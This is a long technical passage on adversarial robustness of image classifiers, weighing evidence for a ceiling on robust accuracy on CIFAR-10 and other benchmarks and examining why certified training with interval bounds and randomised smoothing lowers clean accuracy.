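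In two dimensions, a few thousand examples allow fairly narrow kernels. Scott's rule, a common guideline, sets the kernel width to the spread of the data times n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. For 5,000 examples in two dimensions, the factor is 0.24. For the 5,000 training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class in 3,072 dimensions, it is 0.997, so the kernel around each picture is about as wide as the whole class.

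Distances also become a poor guide to the label. In the earlier example with 3,072 independent values between 0 and 1, only the first value determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. The squared distance from a new input to a training example averages 512 and varies by about 10 from one training example to another. Being in the wrong class adds only 0.25 on average, so the nearest training example has the wrong label almost half the time. With Scott's bandwidth, the nearest examples dominate the estimated posterior, so the estimate also favours the wrong class for almost half of all new inputs. Measuring overlap by the estimate's errors on new inputs would give nearly 50%.

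The same estimate can also yield almost no overlap. If we draw inputs from the estimated density itself, each one lies so much closer to its own training example than to any other that its label is practically certain. The result therefore depends on where we evaluate the density rather than on how the classes overlap. Pixel values in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the effect is less extreme than in this example, but the choice of evaluation points still matters.

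Zhang and Sun also don't explain how they computed the integrals in Equation 27 for images. The software they describe for blurring works on a grid of points, which is practical for two-dimensional data. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a grid with only two points per dimension would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points, so they must have used some approximation.

### What a ceiling of 67.49% would require

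If 67.49% were the true ceiling, that would also limit what the CIFAR-10 distribution could look like. Call a picture isolated if no picture from another class lies within 2ε of it. A classifier can assign each isolated picture's label to every point within ε of it, and assign all other points the most common class among the remaining pictures. It is then robustly right about all isolated pictures and at least a tenth of the others, so its robust error is at most nine tenths of the share of pictures that aren't isolated.

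If no classifier had a robust error below 32.51% at ε = 2/255, at least 36% of all pictures would have to differ from some picture of another class by no more than four of the 256 brightness levels in any colour value.

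## How much do the classes in image benchmarks overlap?

Researchers measured how close CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are to each other and found no pairs as close as a ceiling of 67.49% would require. However, a sample of 50,000 pictures could easily miss such pairs. Other evidence comes from people's labels for both the original test pictures and attacked versions of them.

### Distances between differently labelled images

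*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The four benchmarks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes). The table gives the smallest distances, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range. The last two columns come from a control experiment in which every image got a random label.

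| Benchmark | 2ε at the usual ε | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels | Test to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Two images conflict only if they lie within 2ε of each other, and with the true labels no pair in the table is that close. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 54 brightness levels apart, while 2ε is 16 levels at ε = 8/255 and 4 levels at ε = 2/255. The ceiling for the training set itself is therefore 100% at both radii.

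Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. These duplicates are class overlap, but in Restricted ImageNet they force only three errors in more than 250,000 training images.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on data that included the test images. Their CIFAR-10 network then had a clean accuracy of 100% and an accuracy of 99.99% under attack at 8/255. So a standard architecture can come close to a perfect robust classifier for the test set when its training data include the test images.

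*OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes are also separated in Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. But the distances it measures are between features that trained networks extract from the images, so they can't be compared with a perturbation radius in pixels.

### Why a gap in the sample proves little

The control experiment shows that the smallest distance between training images with different labels can't distinguish a population ceiling of 100% from one of 10%. With random labels, each CIFAR-10 image is equally likely to have any of the ten labels, so the Bayes error is 90% and the population ceiling is 10%. But the closest training images with different random labels were still 32 levels apart, twice the conflict distance at 8/255, so the ceiling for the randomly labelled training set is also 100%.

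The training set contains almost no close pairs. Two images get different random labels nine times in ten, so if two pairs had been closer than 32 levels, the chance of missing both would have been only about 1%. Zhang and Sun's ceiling depends on pairs within 4 levels, and the training set probably contains none, even within the same class.

Average distances are just as uninformative. CIFAR-10 training images are on average 0.479 from their nearest neighbour with a different label, and 0.476 when the labels are random.

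The experiment provides some evidence of real separation. At least one pair of training images is only 32 levels apart, and every pair closer than 54 levels shares its true label. If labels often changed over such distances, some of these pairs should have had different labels. But pairs that close may well be near-copies of one photograph or images with little detail, so they aren't a good guide to what surrounds a typical image. The evidence is better for SVHN, where random labels produced a conflict in the training set but the true labels, after the exclusions, did not.

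Bhagoji and colleagues solved the matching problem for real images instead of measuring only the smallest distances. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed the exact ceiling for those 4,000 images. They used the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and the classes numbered 3 and 7 in the other datasets, such as cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They report similar results for other pairs.

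| Benchmark | L∞ radius at which the bound on robust error rises above zero | L2 radius beyond which adversarial training failed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 0.5 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | just above 0.2 (51/255) | 1.5 |

At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The L2 column describes the trained networks. Their losses were higher than the matching bound requires, especially for CIFAR-10, so the networks' failures don't show that the classes overlap at those radii.

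The CIFAR-10 threshold also depends on the sample. Bhagoji and colleagues found no conflicts up to ε = 0.2 among 4,000 images from two classes. Yang and colleagues examined 50,000 images from ten classes, and the closest pair they found was 0.212 apart, so it conflicts at half that distance, or about 0.106. Adding images to a sample can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged, so neither 0.2 nor 0.106 is a threshold for the population.

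We also can't judge from separation how easily a network can learn to be robust. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every image of another class and still be closer to one of them than to any image of its own class. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes variants of MNIST that have the same distance between classes but yield different robust accuracies. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), CIFAR-10 networks had the best overall accuracy when trained with a radius less than a fifth of the one suggested by class separation.

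### Replacing each image with a cloud

To account for unseen images, Pydi and Jog assume that each known image represents many similar ones. They replace it with a narrow Gaussian distribution by adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The distributions of different classes always overlap a little, so the lower bound on robust error is positive at every radius.

For a single pair of images we can calculate the effect with the bell-curve formula. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are an L2 distance of 4 apart. Without clouds, they don't conflict until ε reaches 2. With clouds, the robust Bayes error is Φ((ε − 2)/σ), which at ε = 0.5 gives the following values:

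| σ | Robust Bayes error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the images themselves) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| 1 | 6.68% | 93.32% |
| 2 | 22.66% | 77.34% |

If two classes have the same number of images, we can pair their clouds one to one and average the errors of the pairs. This average is a lower bound on robust error if the population consists of such clouds.

But every row uses the same two pictures, so the result depends on the width we choose, as it does with kernel density estimates. We could choose the σ that best predicts new pictures, but independent noise would still be a poor model of them. It makes a photograph grainy, whereas another photograph of the same dog differs in pose, lighting and background. The cloud calculation gives the overlap that would follow from an assumption about unseen pictures, and the matching calculation without clouds corresponds to the assumption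 that there are no unseen pictures.

### What annotators' doubts measure

A picture may be ambiguous even if no two pictures are close. Zhang and Sun claim that real images have uncertain labels, and cite as evidence that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced this dataset in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They asked online workers to classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and collected about 50 answers for each.

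A third is not a large share with that many answers per picture. Suppose every picture is perfectly clear, but each worker mislabels 1% of pictures by accident. The chance that all 50 workers agree on a picture is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. About 40% of the pictures would therefore appear to have uncertain labels, even though the average share of dissenting votes would be only 1%.

The size of the disagreement matters more than the number of images with any disagreement. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2023) estimates the Bayes error for two classes by averaging the probability of the less likely class over all images. The probabilities come from soft labels, which give the probability of each class instead of a single answer. The paper concludes that recent networks may have reached or nearly reached the Bayes error on some benchmarks.

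If the soft labels are shares of votes, having few voters biases the estimate downward. With one voter per image, the smaller share is always zero, and so is the estimate. With 50 voters and a true probability of one half, the smaller share averages about 44% instead of 50%. The bias is much smaller for images on which nearly everyone agrees. Ushio and colleagues proved that the bias shrinks faster as votes are added when the classes are better separated.

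Ushio and colleagues also studied distorted soft labels, and showed that even perfectly calibrated ones can give a badly wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images with a soft label of 70% "cat" are labelled "cat". Suppose half of all images are cats, half are dogs, and an annotator answers "50% cat" every time. These answers are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50%, even if every picture is unmistakable. The remedy Ushio and colleagues propose, isotonic calibration, adjusts the soft labels without changing their order, so it needs labels that already rank the images correctly.

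An annotator's doubt about a picture also differs from randomness in the benchmark's label. The Bayes error depends on how often pictures with exactly the same pixels would carry each label in the benchmark. If 15 of 50 workers call a blurry animal a dog, that doesn't mean 30% of such pictures are labelled "dog". The workers may have missed a detail that identifies the animal, or they may be guessing. Conversely, the votes would show no uncertainty if all 50 workers chose "cat", even though the benchmark's label could be "dog".

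People's uncertainty about CIFAR-10 images seems to overstate how random the labels are. One network has a lower clean error than Zhang and Sun's estimate of the Bayes error, so it must be using information in the pixels that their estimate treats as missing.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2022) use CIFAR-10H to give each picture an uncertainty score, which is high when annotators prefer a class other than the benchmark's label. The pictures that leading networks misclassify have much higher scores than randomly chosen ones. Zhang and Evans therefore estimate how robust a classifier can be if its errors fall on pictures with high scores, and get more accurate limits than earlier methods that ignored the labels. But their limit applies only to classifiers that misclassify at least a specified share of pictures. A classifier with fewer errors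 could exceed it, so it isn't a ceiling in the sense used here.

For all these estimates, the annotators saw images without adversarial perturbations, so we can at best use their answers to estimate the ceiling on accuracy at ε = 0.

### Perturbations that change what people see

If a small perturbation makes people see a different object, the original label may no longer be right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how often this can happen with MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test digits, they looked for a similar training image of a different digit, rotating and shifting the candidates slightly to improve the fit. They then changed the test digit towards the best candidate as far as the perturbation radius allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

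Forty people then classified a mix of original and altered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

| L∞ radius | Automatic alterations that changed the perceived digit | Handmade alterations that did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It gave the digit's original label for 96% of the automatic alterations at that radius, but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of them. It agreed with the evaluators on 12% of the handmade alterations. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed answers that people would consider wrong.

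This experiment also shows that human perception doesn't determine the ceiling. People saw a new digit in 88% of the handmade alterations, yet the certified network has a robust accuracy of about 87% at the same radius, so the ceiling is at least that high. Because robust accuracy counts the original label as correct, an altered 3 that looks like a 5 lowers the ceiling only if the adversary can also produce the same image, or one like it, from a real 5 in the dataset.

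In MNIST, most pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). At radius 0.4, an adversary can lighten a black pixel only to 0.4 and darken a white one only to 0.6. A program can therefore recover most of the original digit by turning every value below 0.5 black and every value above it white. People instead read the new grey strokes as part of the digit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered images, because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white.

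Colour photographs use the whole brightness range, so this trick doesn't work for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and perturbations of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. Both radii are at least three times the usual 8/255.

### Human performance at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the usual radius directly. They trained a large network on attacked images, including 300 million synthetic ones. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, where it misclassified 2,629 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, then classified the attacked versions of these images.

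The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 44%. Each person did much worse on the attacked images than on the originals. If we assume that they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently created a convincing picture of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

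The researchers also predicted how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms vanish as N and D grow, and E remains. They let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images. For images that match the real distribution perfectly, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Just reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10²¹ for their best network.

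Bartoldson and colleagues take the similarity between this prediction and the human score as support for a limit near 90%. But neither number is a ceiling for every classifier. The constant E includes all the error that more parameters and data don't remove, so it reflects the limits of one architecture and one training method as well as any class overlap. In their own fits, E also depends on the synthetic data. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond any network they trained.

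The human score may be too high or too low as a limit on classifiers' robust accuracy. The attacks targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues caution that the scores don't measure how people would do if they were the targets. An attack aimed at people might fool them on many of the 7,371 images that the study assumes they get right. A classifier could also be right where people fail, as the certified MNIST network was.

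Still, the invalid images are the best evidence that CIFAR-10 classes may overlap at 8/255. When an attack turns a horse into a convincing deer, a real photograph of a deer might lie within 8/255 of the altered image, though nobody has shown this. The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, which gives a rough idea of how much overlap this attack may have found, and a stronger attack might find more.

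### The best networks at 8/255

RobustBench, a leaderboard that compares networks under the same attacks, still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first in April 2026, with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. RobustBench listed MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, second. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models, ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the higher figure. The 98 CIFAR-10 models it lists for this radius average 53.44%, and the newest date from 2024. The best known result therefore appears to have stayed at about 74% for two years.

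These are all accuracies under attack. Certified values at this radius are far lower, such as the 32.04% of Gowal and colleagues.

Networks do much better at smaller radii. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained a single network that takes the expected radius as an extra input. The network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 82.32% at 2/255 and 46.63% at 8/255. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so both numbers may be somewhat too high.

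### Implications for the ceiling at 2/255 and 8/255

The 73.71% result is also evidence against Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255, because a network that is robust at an image within 8/255 is also robust there within 2/255. If the network's robust accuracy on the test set were no more than 67.49% at 2/255, at least 622 images would have an adversarial example within 2/255 even though AutoAttack failed to find one within 8/255. AutoAttack does miss some adversarial examples, but for MeanSparse the adapted attack lowered the score at 8/255 by only about two points. Accuracy under attack therefore independently supports the certified results from randomised smoothing, which already put the ceiling at 2/255 above 67.49%.

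The table shows what each type of evidence implies for the CIFAR-10 population.

| Evidence | Ceiling at 2/255 | Ceiling at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between known images | No limit below 100%, but the sample could hide a much lower one | The same |
| Gaussian clouds around known images | Depends on the chosen σ | Depends on the chosen σ |
| Annotators' doubts and clean accuracy | Uncertain labels alone probably cost at most about 2.4 points | The same, with any further loss due to nearby images |
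| Human performance on attacked images | Not measured | Some overlap is plausible; 90% is neither a floor nor a cap |
| Certified classifiers | Almost certainly above 67.49% | At least about 32% |
| Accuracy under attack | Probably around 80% or higher | Probably around 74% or higher |

The two radii differ mainly in how much robust accuracy we know is achievable. At 2/255, certificates and attacks together put networks within perhaps 20 points of perfect robustness. At 8/255, the certificates guarantee far less, and the invalid images give some reason to expect a ceiling below 100%. But no measurement so far shows that the limit on robust accuracy at either radius is much lower than the limit on clean accuracy.

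## Does overlap explain why certified training lowers clean accuracy?

Certified training greatly lowers clean accuracy. Most recent papers on certified training use the same seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, which classifies 91.27% of test images correctly after ordinary training. After training with AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, its clean accuracy is 79.21% at an L∞ training radius of 2/255 and 53.69% at 8/255. Zhang and Sun argue that overlap makes such losses inevitable. Another possible cause is the method of proof, because a network that a verifier can handle may have to be a worse classifier.

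### A ceiling without a trade-off

A ceiling is a limit on the robust accuracy that any classifier can reach, while a trade-off means that the most robust classifier isn't the most accurate one. The two equal bell curves have a ceiling but no trade-off, because switching classes at zero maximizes both clean and robust accuracy. The example with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 has both a ceiling and a trade-off. Its most accurate classifier is right on 60% of inputs, while its most robust one is right on only 50%.

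A classifier's robust accuracy never exceeds its clean accuracy, so the most robust classifier has a clean accuracy at least as high as the ceiling on robust accuracy. If there is a trade-off, meaning that this classifier falls short of the best clean accuracy, then the ceiling is also below the best clean accuracy. The trade-off can't lower clean accuracy by more than the gap between the two. In the 0.6/0.4 example, the gap is ten points, and clean accuracy falls by all ten.

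Bell curves can also produce a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy if their features have different spreads. In Kumano's formulas for L2 perturbations, the best clean weights are Σ⁻¹μ and the best robust weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. These weights point in the same direction only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is true when the features are independent and equally spread.

Suppose one feature has class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature has class means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best clean classifier almost never errs. It gives the second feature 25 times the weight of the first because the second hardly varies within a class. But an adversary with an L2 radius of 1 can flip nearly all of that classifier's answers. The most robust classifier relies mainly on the first feature, and has a robust error of 12.9% and a clean error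 of 1.1%. The adversary therefore lowers the highest achievable accuracy by almost 13 points, while choosing the most robust classifier lowers clean accuracy by about one point.

### Many weak features

The best-known trade-off theorem comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a distribution with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and has the wrong sign otherwise. Each of d further features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

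p/(1 − p) × δ

against an L∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all 900 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. At ε = 0.2, an adversary can shift every weak feature by 0.2 towards the other class, so that the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right on 95% of inputs, with or without the adversary.

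No classifier does better on both counts, because shifting the weak features of an ordinary cat gives it the same distribution as a misleading dog, meaning one whose first feature has the wrong sign. A classifier that recognises misleading dogs therefore gets these shifted cats wrong. Misleading inputs make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most a fifth of them. It can then be right on at most a fifth of the shifted ordinary inputs, and 0.95 × 0.2 gives the theorem's 19%.

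The ceiling in this example is 95%, and it already applies at ε = 0.1, where the adversary can move the mean of every weak feature to zero. The Bayes error is below 0.13%, so the ceiling comes almost entirely from overlap at radius ε. The theorem covers every classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, discussed below, describes it as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument above doesn't use linearity. The theorem does assume unlimited data, and that much of the useful information lies in features so weak that the adversary can reverse each one.

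Tsipras and colleagues also report an experiment that seems to support a lasting trade-off. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

A gap that grows with more data can still close later. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analysed linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes, with a loss that is linear in the score. If ε is smaller than the mean of every feature, the gap in clean loss between robust and ordinary training can widen at first, but it eventually shrinks to zero. If ε is larger than every mean, the gap keeps widening towards a positive limit. Experiments use a finite number of images, so their results don't always show whether a widening gap would eventually close.

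### Labels that alternate

A simpler example has only one feature and no random labels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always predicts the same label has clean and robust errors of 50% each.

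This trade-off depends on the width of the stripes. If each stripe has width w, a classifier that follows them all is not robust within ε of each boundary, so its robust accuracy is about 1 − 2ε/w. Once w exceeds 4ε, this is above one half, and following the stripes maximizes both clean and robust accuracy. For the trade-off to explain the drop in clean accuracy, the labels therefore have to alternate every few multiples of ε over much of the input space.

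Zhang, Xing and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES, around the same trade-off. Its loss has one term for the error on clean inputs and another that penalises changes in the prediction within ε of an input, with a weight that balances the two. In the stripes example, putting nearly all the weight on the first term leads to the Bayes classifier, and putting nearly all of it on the second leads to the constant classifier.

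### Do separated classes rule out a trade-off?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on image benchmarks isn't inherent. They prove that if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the closest class, much like a nearest-neighbor classifier. Its score for each class is the distance to that class divided by r. These scores change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so robustness doesn't require an erratic function.

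The theorem assumes that the classes are separated for every input that could occur, and constructing its classifier requires knowing all those inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances only between known images. In reply to Tsipras and colleagues, they say that image benchmarks appear to be separated but the weak-feature distribution isn't, because its first feature is noisy and its bell curves have unbounded tails.

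But a sample from the weak-feature distribution would pass the same test. With 900 weak features, two inputs are almost never within 2ε = 0.4 of each other, so the classes would look well separated in 50,000 examples even though the trade-off would still exist.

Yang and colleagues also point to poor generalisation as a cause of the drop in accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 0.031, correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and 83.51% of clean test images. Under a PGD attack, it correctly classified 93.45% of the training images and 43.51% of the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't by itself show whether overlap or poor generalisation is responsible, because a network can also memorise training images from overlapping classes and will then fail on new ones.

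Their dropout experiment is better evidence. Dropout switches off random units during training, which discourages memorising. With it, one SVHN network improved from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean test images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. Dropout doesn't alter the data, so overlap can't have caused the accuracy losses that dropout reversed.

### How far the boundary has to move

Even where a trade-off exists, it may be small. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision regions of the most robust classifier and those of the Bayes classifier. This distance is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, it is at most a constant times √ε, which improves to a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth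 enough, without corners or sharp bends.

The theorem covers two classes with continuous densities. It also requires one class to overtake the other at a steady rate across the boundary, so that the two densities aren't nearly equal over a wide area. It doesn't cover the 0.6/0.4 example because the posterior in that example jumps.

Moving the decision boundary a short distance from the Bayes boundary lowers clean accuracy only slightly, because the two classes are almost equally likely there. The shifted classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier only in a strip whose width is proportional to the shift, and the largest difference between the class densities in that strip is also proportional to the shift. The loss of clean accuracy therefore grows at most with the square of the shift, which is of order ε² for a smooth boundary and of order ε for a rougher one.

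Two normally distributed classes of unequal size show how small the loss in clean accuracy can be. Their means are +2 and −2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the class centered at +2 makes up only 20% of the data.

| | Switches at 0.347 | Switches at 0.462 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
| Clean error | 1.74% | 1.79% |
| Robust error at ε = 0.5 | 5.08% | 4.98% |

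The adversary lowers the best possible accuracy by 3.24 points, from 98.26% to 95.02%. The trade-off lowers clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

The theorem gives no usable number for photographs. It puts an upper bound on how far the classifiers can differ, but doesn't prove that they differ. Its constant for smooth boundaries also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying that by ε = 2/255 gives about 24, while no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞. The bound is therefore informative only if the remaining factor, which depends on the unknown densities, is below about 0.04.

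### How interval bounds loosen

Under the theory, overlap can lower clean accuracy, but the theory doesn't predict a loss of 12 or 38 points. The interval bounds used in certified training offer a more direct explanation.

Consider layers of two neurons each. The first layer computes u = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the second computes u + v and u − v. Since u + v = x₁ and u − v = x₂, the two layers together return the original inputs. (Constants can keep every value positive, so that ReLU changes nothing.)

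Now let each input vary by ±0.01. Interval arithmetic correctly finds that u and v can each vary by ±0.01. But u reaches its highest value only when both inputs are at their highest, and then v is exactly in the middle of its range. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection. It lets u and v be highest at the same time and concludes that u + v varies by ±0.02. Each repetition of the two layers doubles the error:

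| Layers | True variation | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.01 | ±0.02 |
| 4 | ±0.01 | ±0.04 |
| 10 | ±0.01 | ±0.32 |
| 20 | ±0.01 | ±10.24 |

If the margin of the correct class is 0.1 plus the variation in the first output, the network is robust at any depth. After ten layers, however, the interval bound on the margin is −0.22, so it cannot certify that the network is robust.

Intervals stay exact if no weight is negative, because every unit then reaches its highest value when all the inputs are at their highest. But such a network can compute only functions that never fall as an input rises, so it can't give a high score in the middle of a range and low scores on both sides. Training for tight intervals therefore favours weights that rarely cancel, which limits the functions the network can compute.

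### What intervals can and cannot certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that this restriction can't always be avoided. Their example has three inputs on a line: −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. The perturbation sets of neighbouring inputs don't touch until ε = 1, yet no ReLU network of any size lets interval arithmetic certify all three inputs at every radius below 1.

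Suppose such a network existed, with a positive score for the middle class and a negative score for the other. Its score would have to be zero at −1 and 1, where the classes meet. Mirman and colleagues proved that if a network gives the same output at both ends of an interval, the bounds that interval arithmetic computes for some strictly smaller interval inside it also include that output. The bounds for some interval between −1 and 1 would therefore include zero, and the certificate would fail.

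A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. If inputs with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, interval analysis cannot certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more inputs. At a radius of 0.5, certification fails with nine inputs. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of these inputs, so the failure comes from the proof method.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, had proved a result that points the other way. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance, and interval arithmetic on the network gives the function's true range on every box to within the same tolerance. Networks that compute the same function can still have tighter or looser bounds, depending on their weights. The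 paper compares two networks that both output 1 − x for inputs between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the outputs of one between 0 and 1, which is the true range, and those of the other between 0 and 1.5.

The two theorems are compatible. At a radius of 0.9 in the three-input example, a robust function stays some positive distance from zero on all three perturbation sets, and a tolerance smaller than that distance is enough for a certificate. As the radius approaches 1, that distance shrinks to zero, so no single tolerance works for every radius.

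Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it can directly explain little of that gap on CIFAR-10. The balls around the closest known training images with different labels touch at a radius of about 0.106, more than three times 8/255, so the benchmarks don't involve the certificates that their theorem proves impossible. The theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that using intervals doesn't by itself lower the highest achievable accuracy at a fixed radius, as long as the robust classifier leaves some margin.

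But their theorem doesn't provide a way to train the network, and the network may be too large to build. Their construction adds up small bumps on a grid that covers the input space, and such a grid is infeasible in 3,072 dimensions. A practical network needs tight bounds with far fewer units, and getting them may lower its accuracy.

### Tighter relaxations

Linear relaxations track which quantities vary together, so they avoid the error in the two-neuron example. They lose precision at ReLU units whose input may be positive or negative. For example, if x varies between −1 and 1 and two units both compute ReLU(x), their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic bounds its magnitude by 1. The usual linear relaxation allows each unit's output to lie anywhere between ReLU(x) and the straight line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, one unit could then output 0.5 and the other 0, so the bound on the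 magnitude of the difference is 0.5.

Tighter bounds don't reliably improve training. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, a method that adds linear relaxations to interval training certified 57.11% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for intervals alone, but at 8/255 it certified 32.59%, compared with 35.28%. Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes this to jumps in the loss surface, which make it harder for training to find good weights.

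### Why smoothing struggles with L∞

Randomised smoothing avoids these problems but has its own in high dimensions. Its L2 guarantee has to reach a radius of ε√d to cover an L∞ adversary of radius ε, where d is the number of colour values in an image. For CIFAR-10, the required L2 radius is 0.43 at ε = 2/255 and 1.74 at ε = 8/255.

With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius stays below 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying anything at 8/255 therefore requires σ above 0.43, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values, σ would have to be above 3.

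For other kinds of noise, the standard deviation must also grow at least in proportion to √d, provided the noise is independent in each colour value and has finite variance. This is because the noisy copies of the original and the perturbed picture must overlap enough to give the same vote, and each additional colour value reduces the overlap. This limits how much robustness the vote shares can prove, but the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate.

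More noise also makes the images harder to classify. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 75.3% with σ = 0.25 and 65.2% with σ = 0.5. With the stronger noise, it certified 9.34% of images at L2 radius 1.5 and none at 2. Deterministic methods certify more than 35% at L∞ 8/255, while smoothing has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255. Overlap at a given radius is the same for both families of methods, so it can't explain why their ranking reverses.

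### Where the accuracy goes on CIFAR-10

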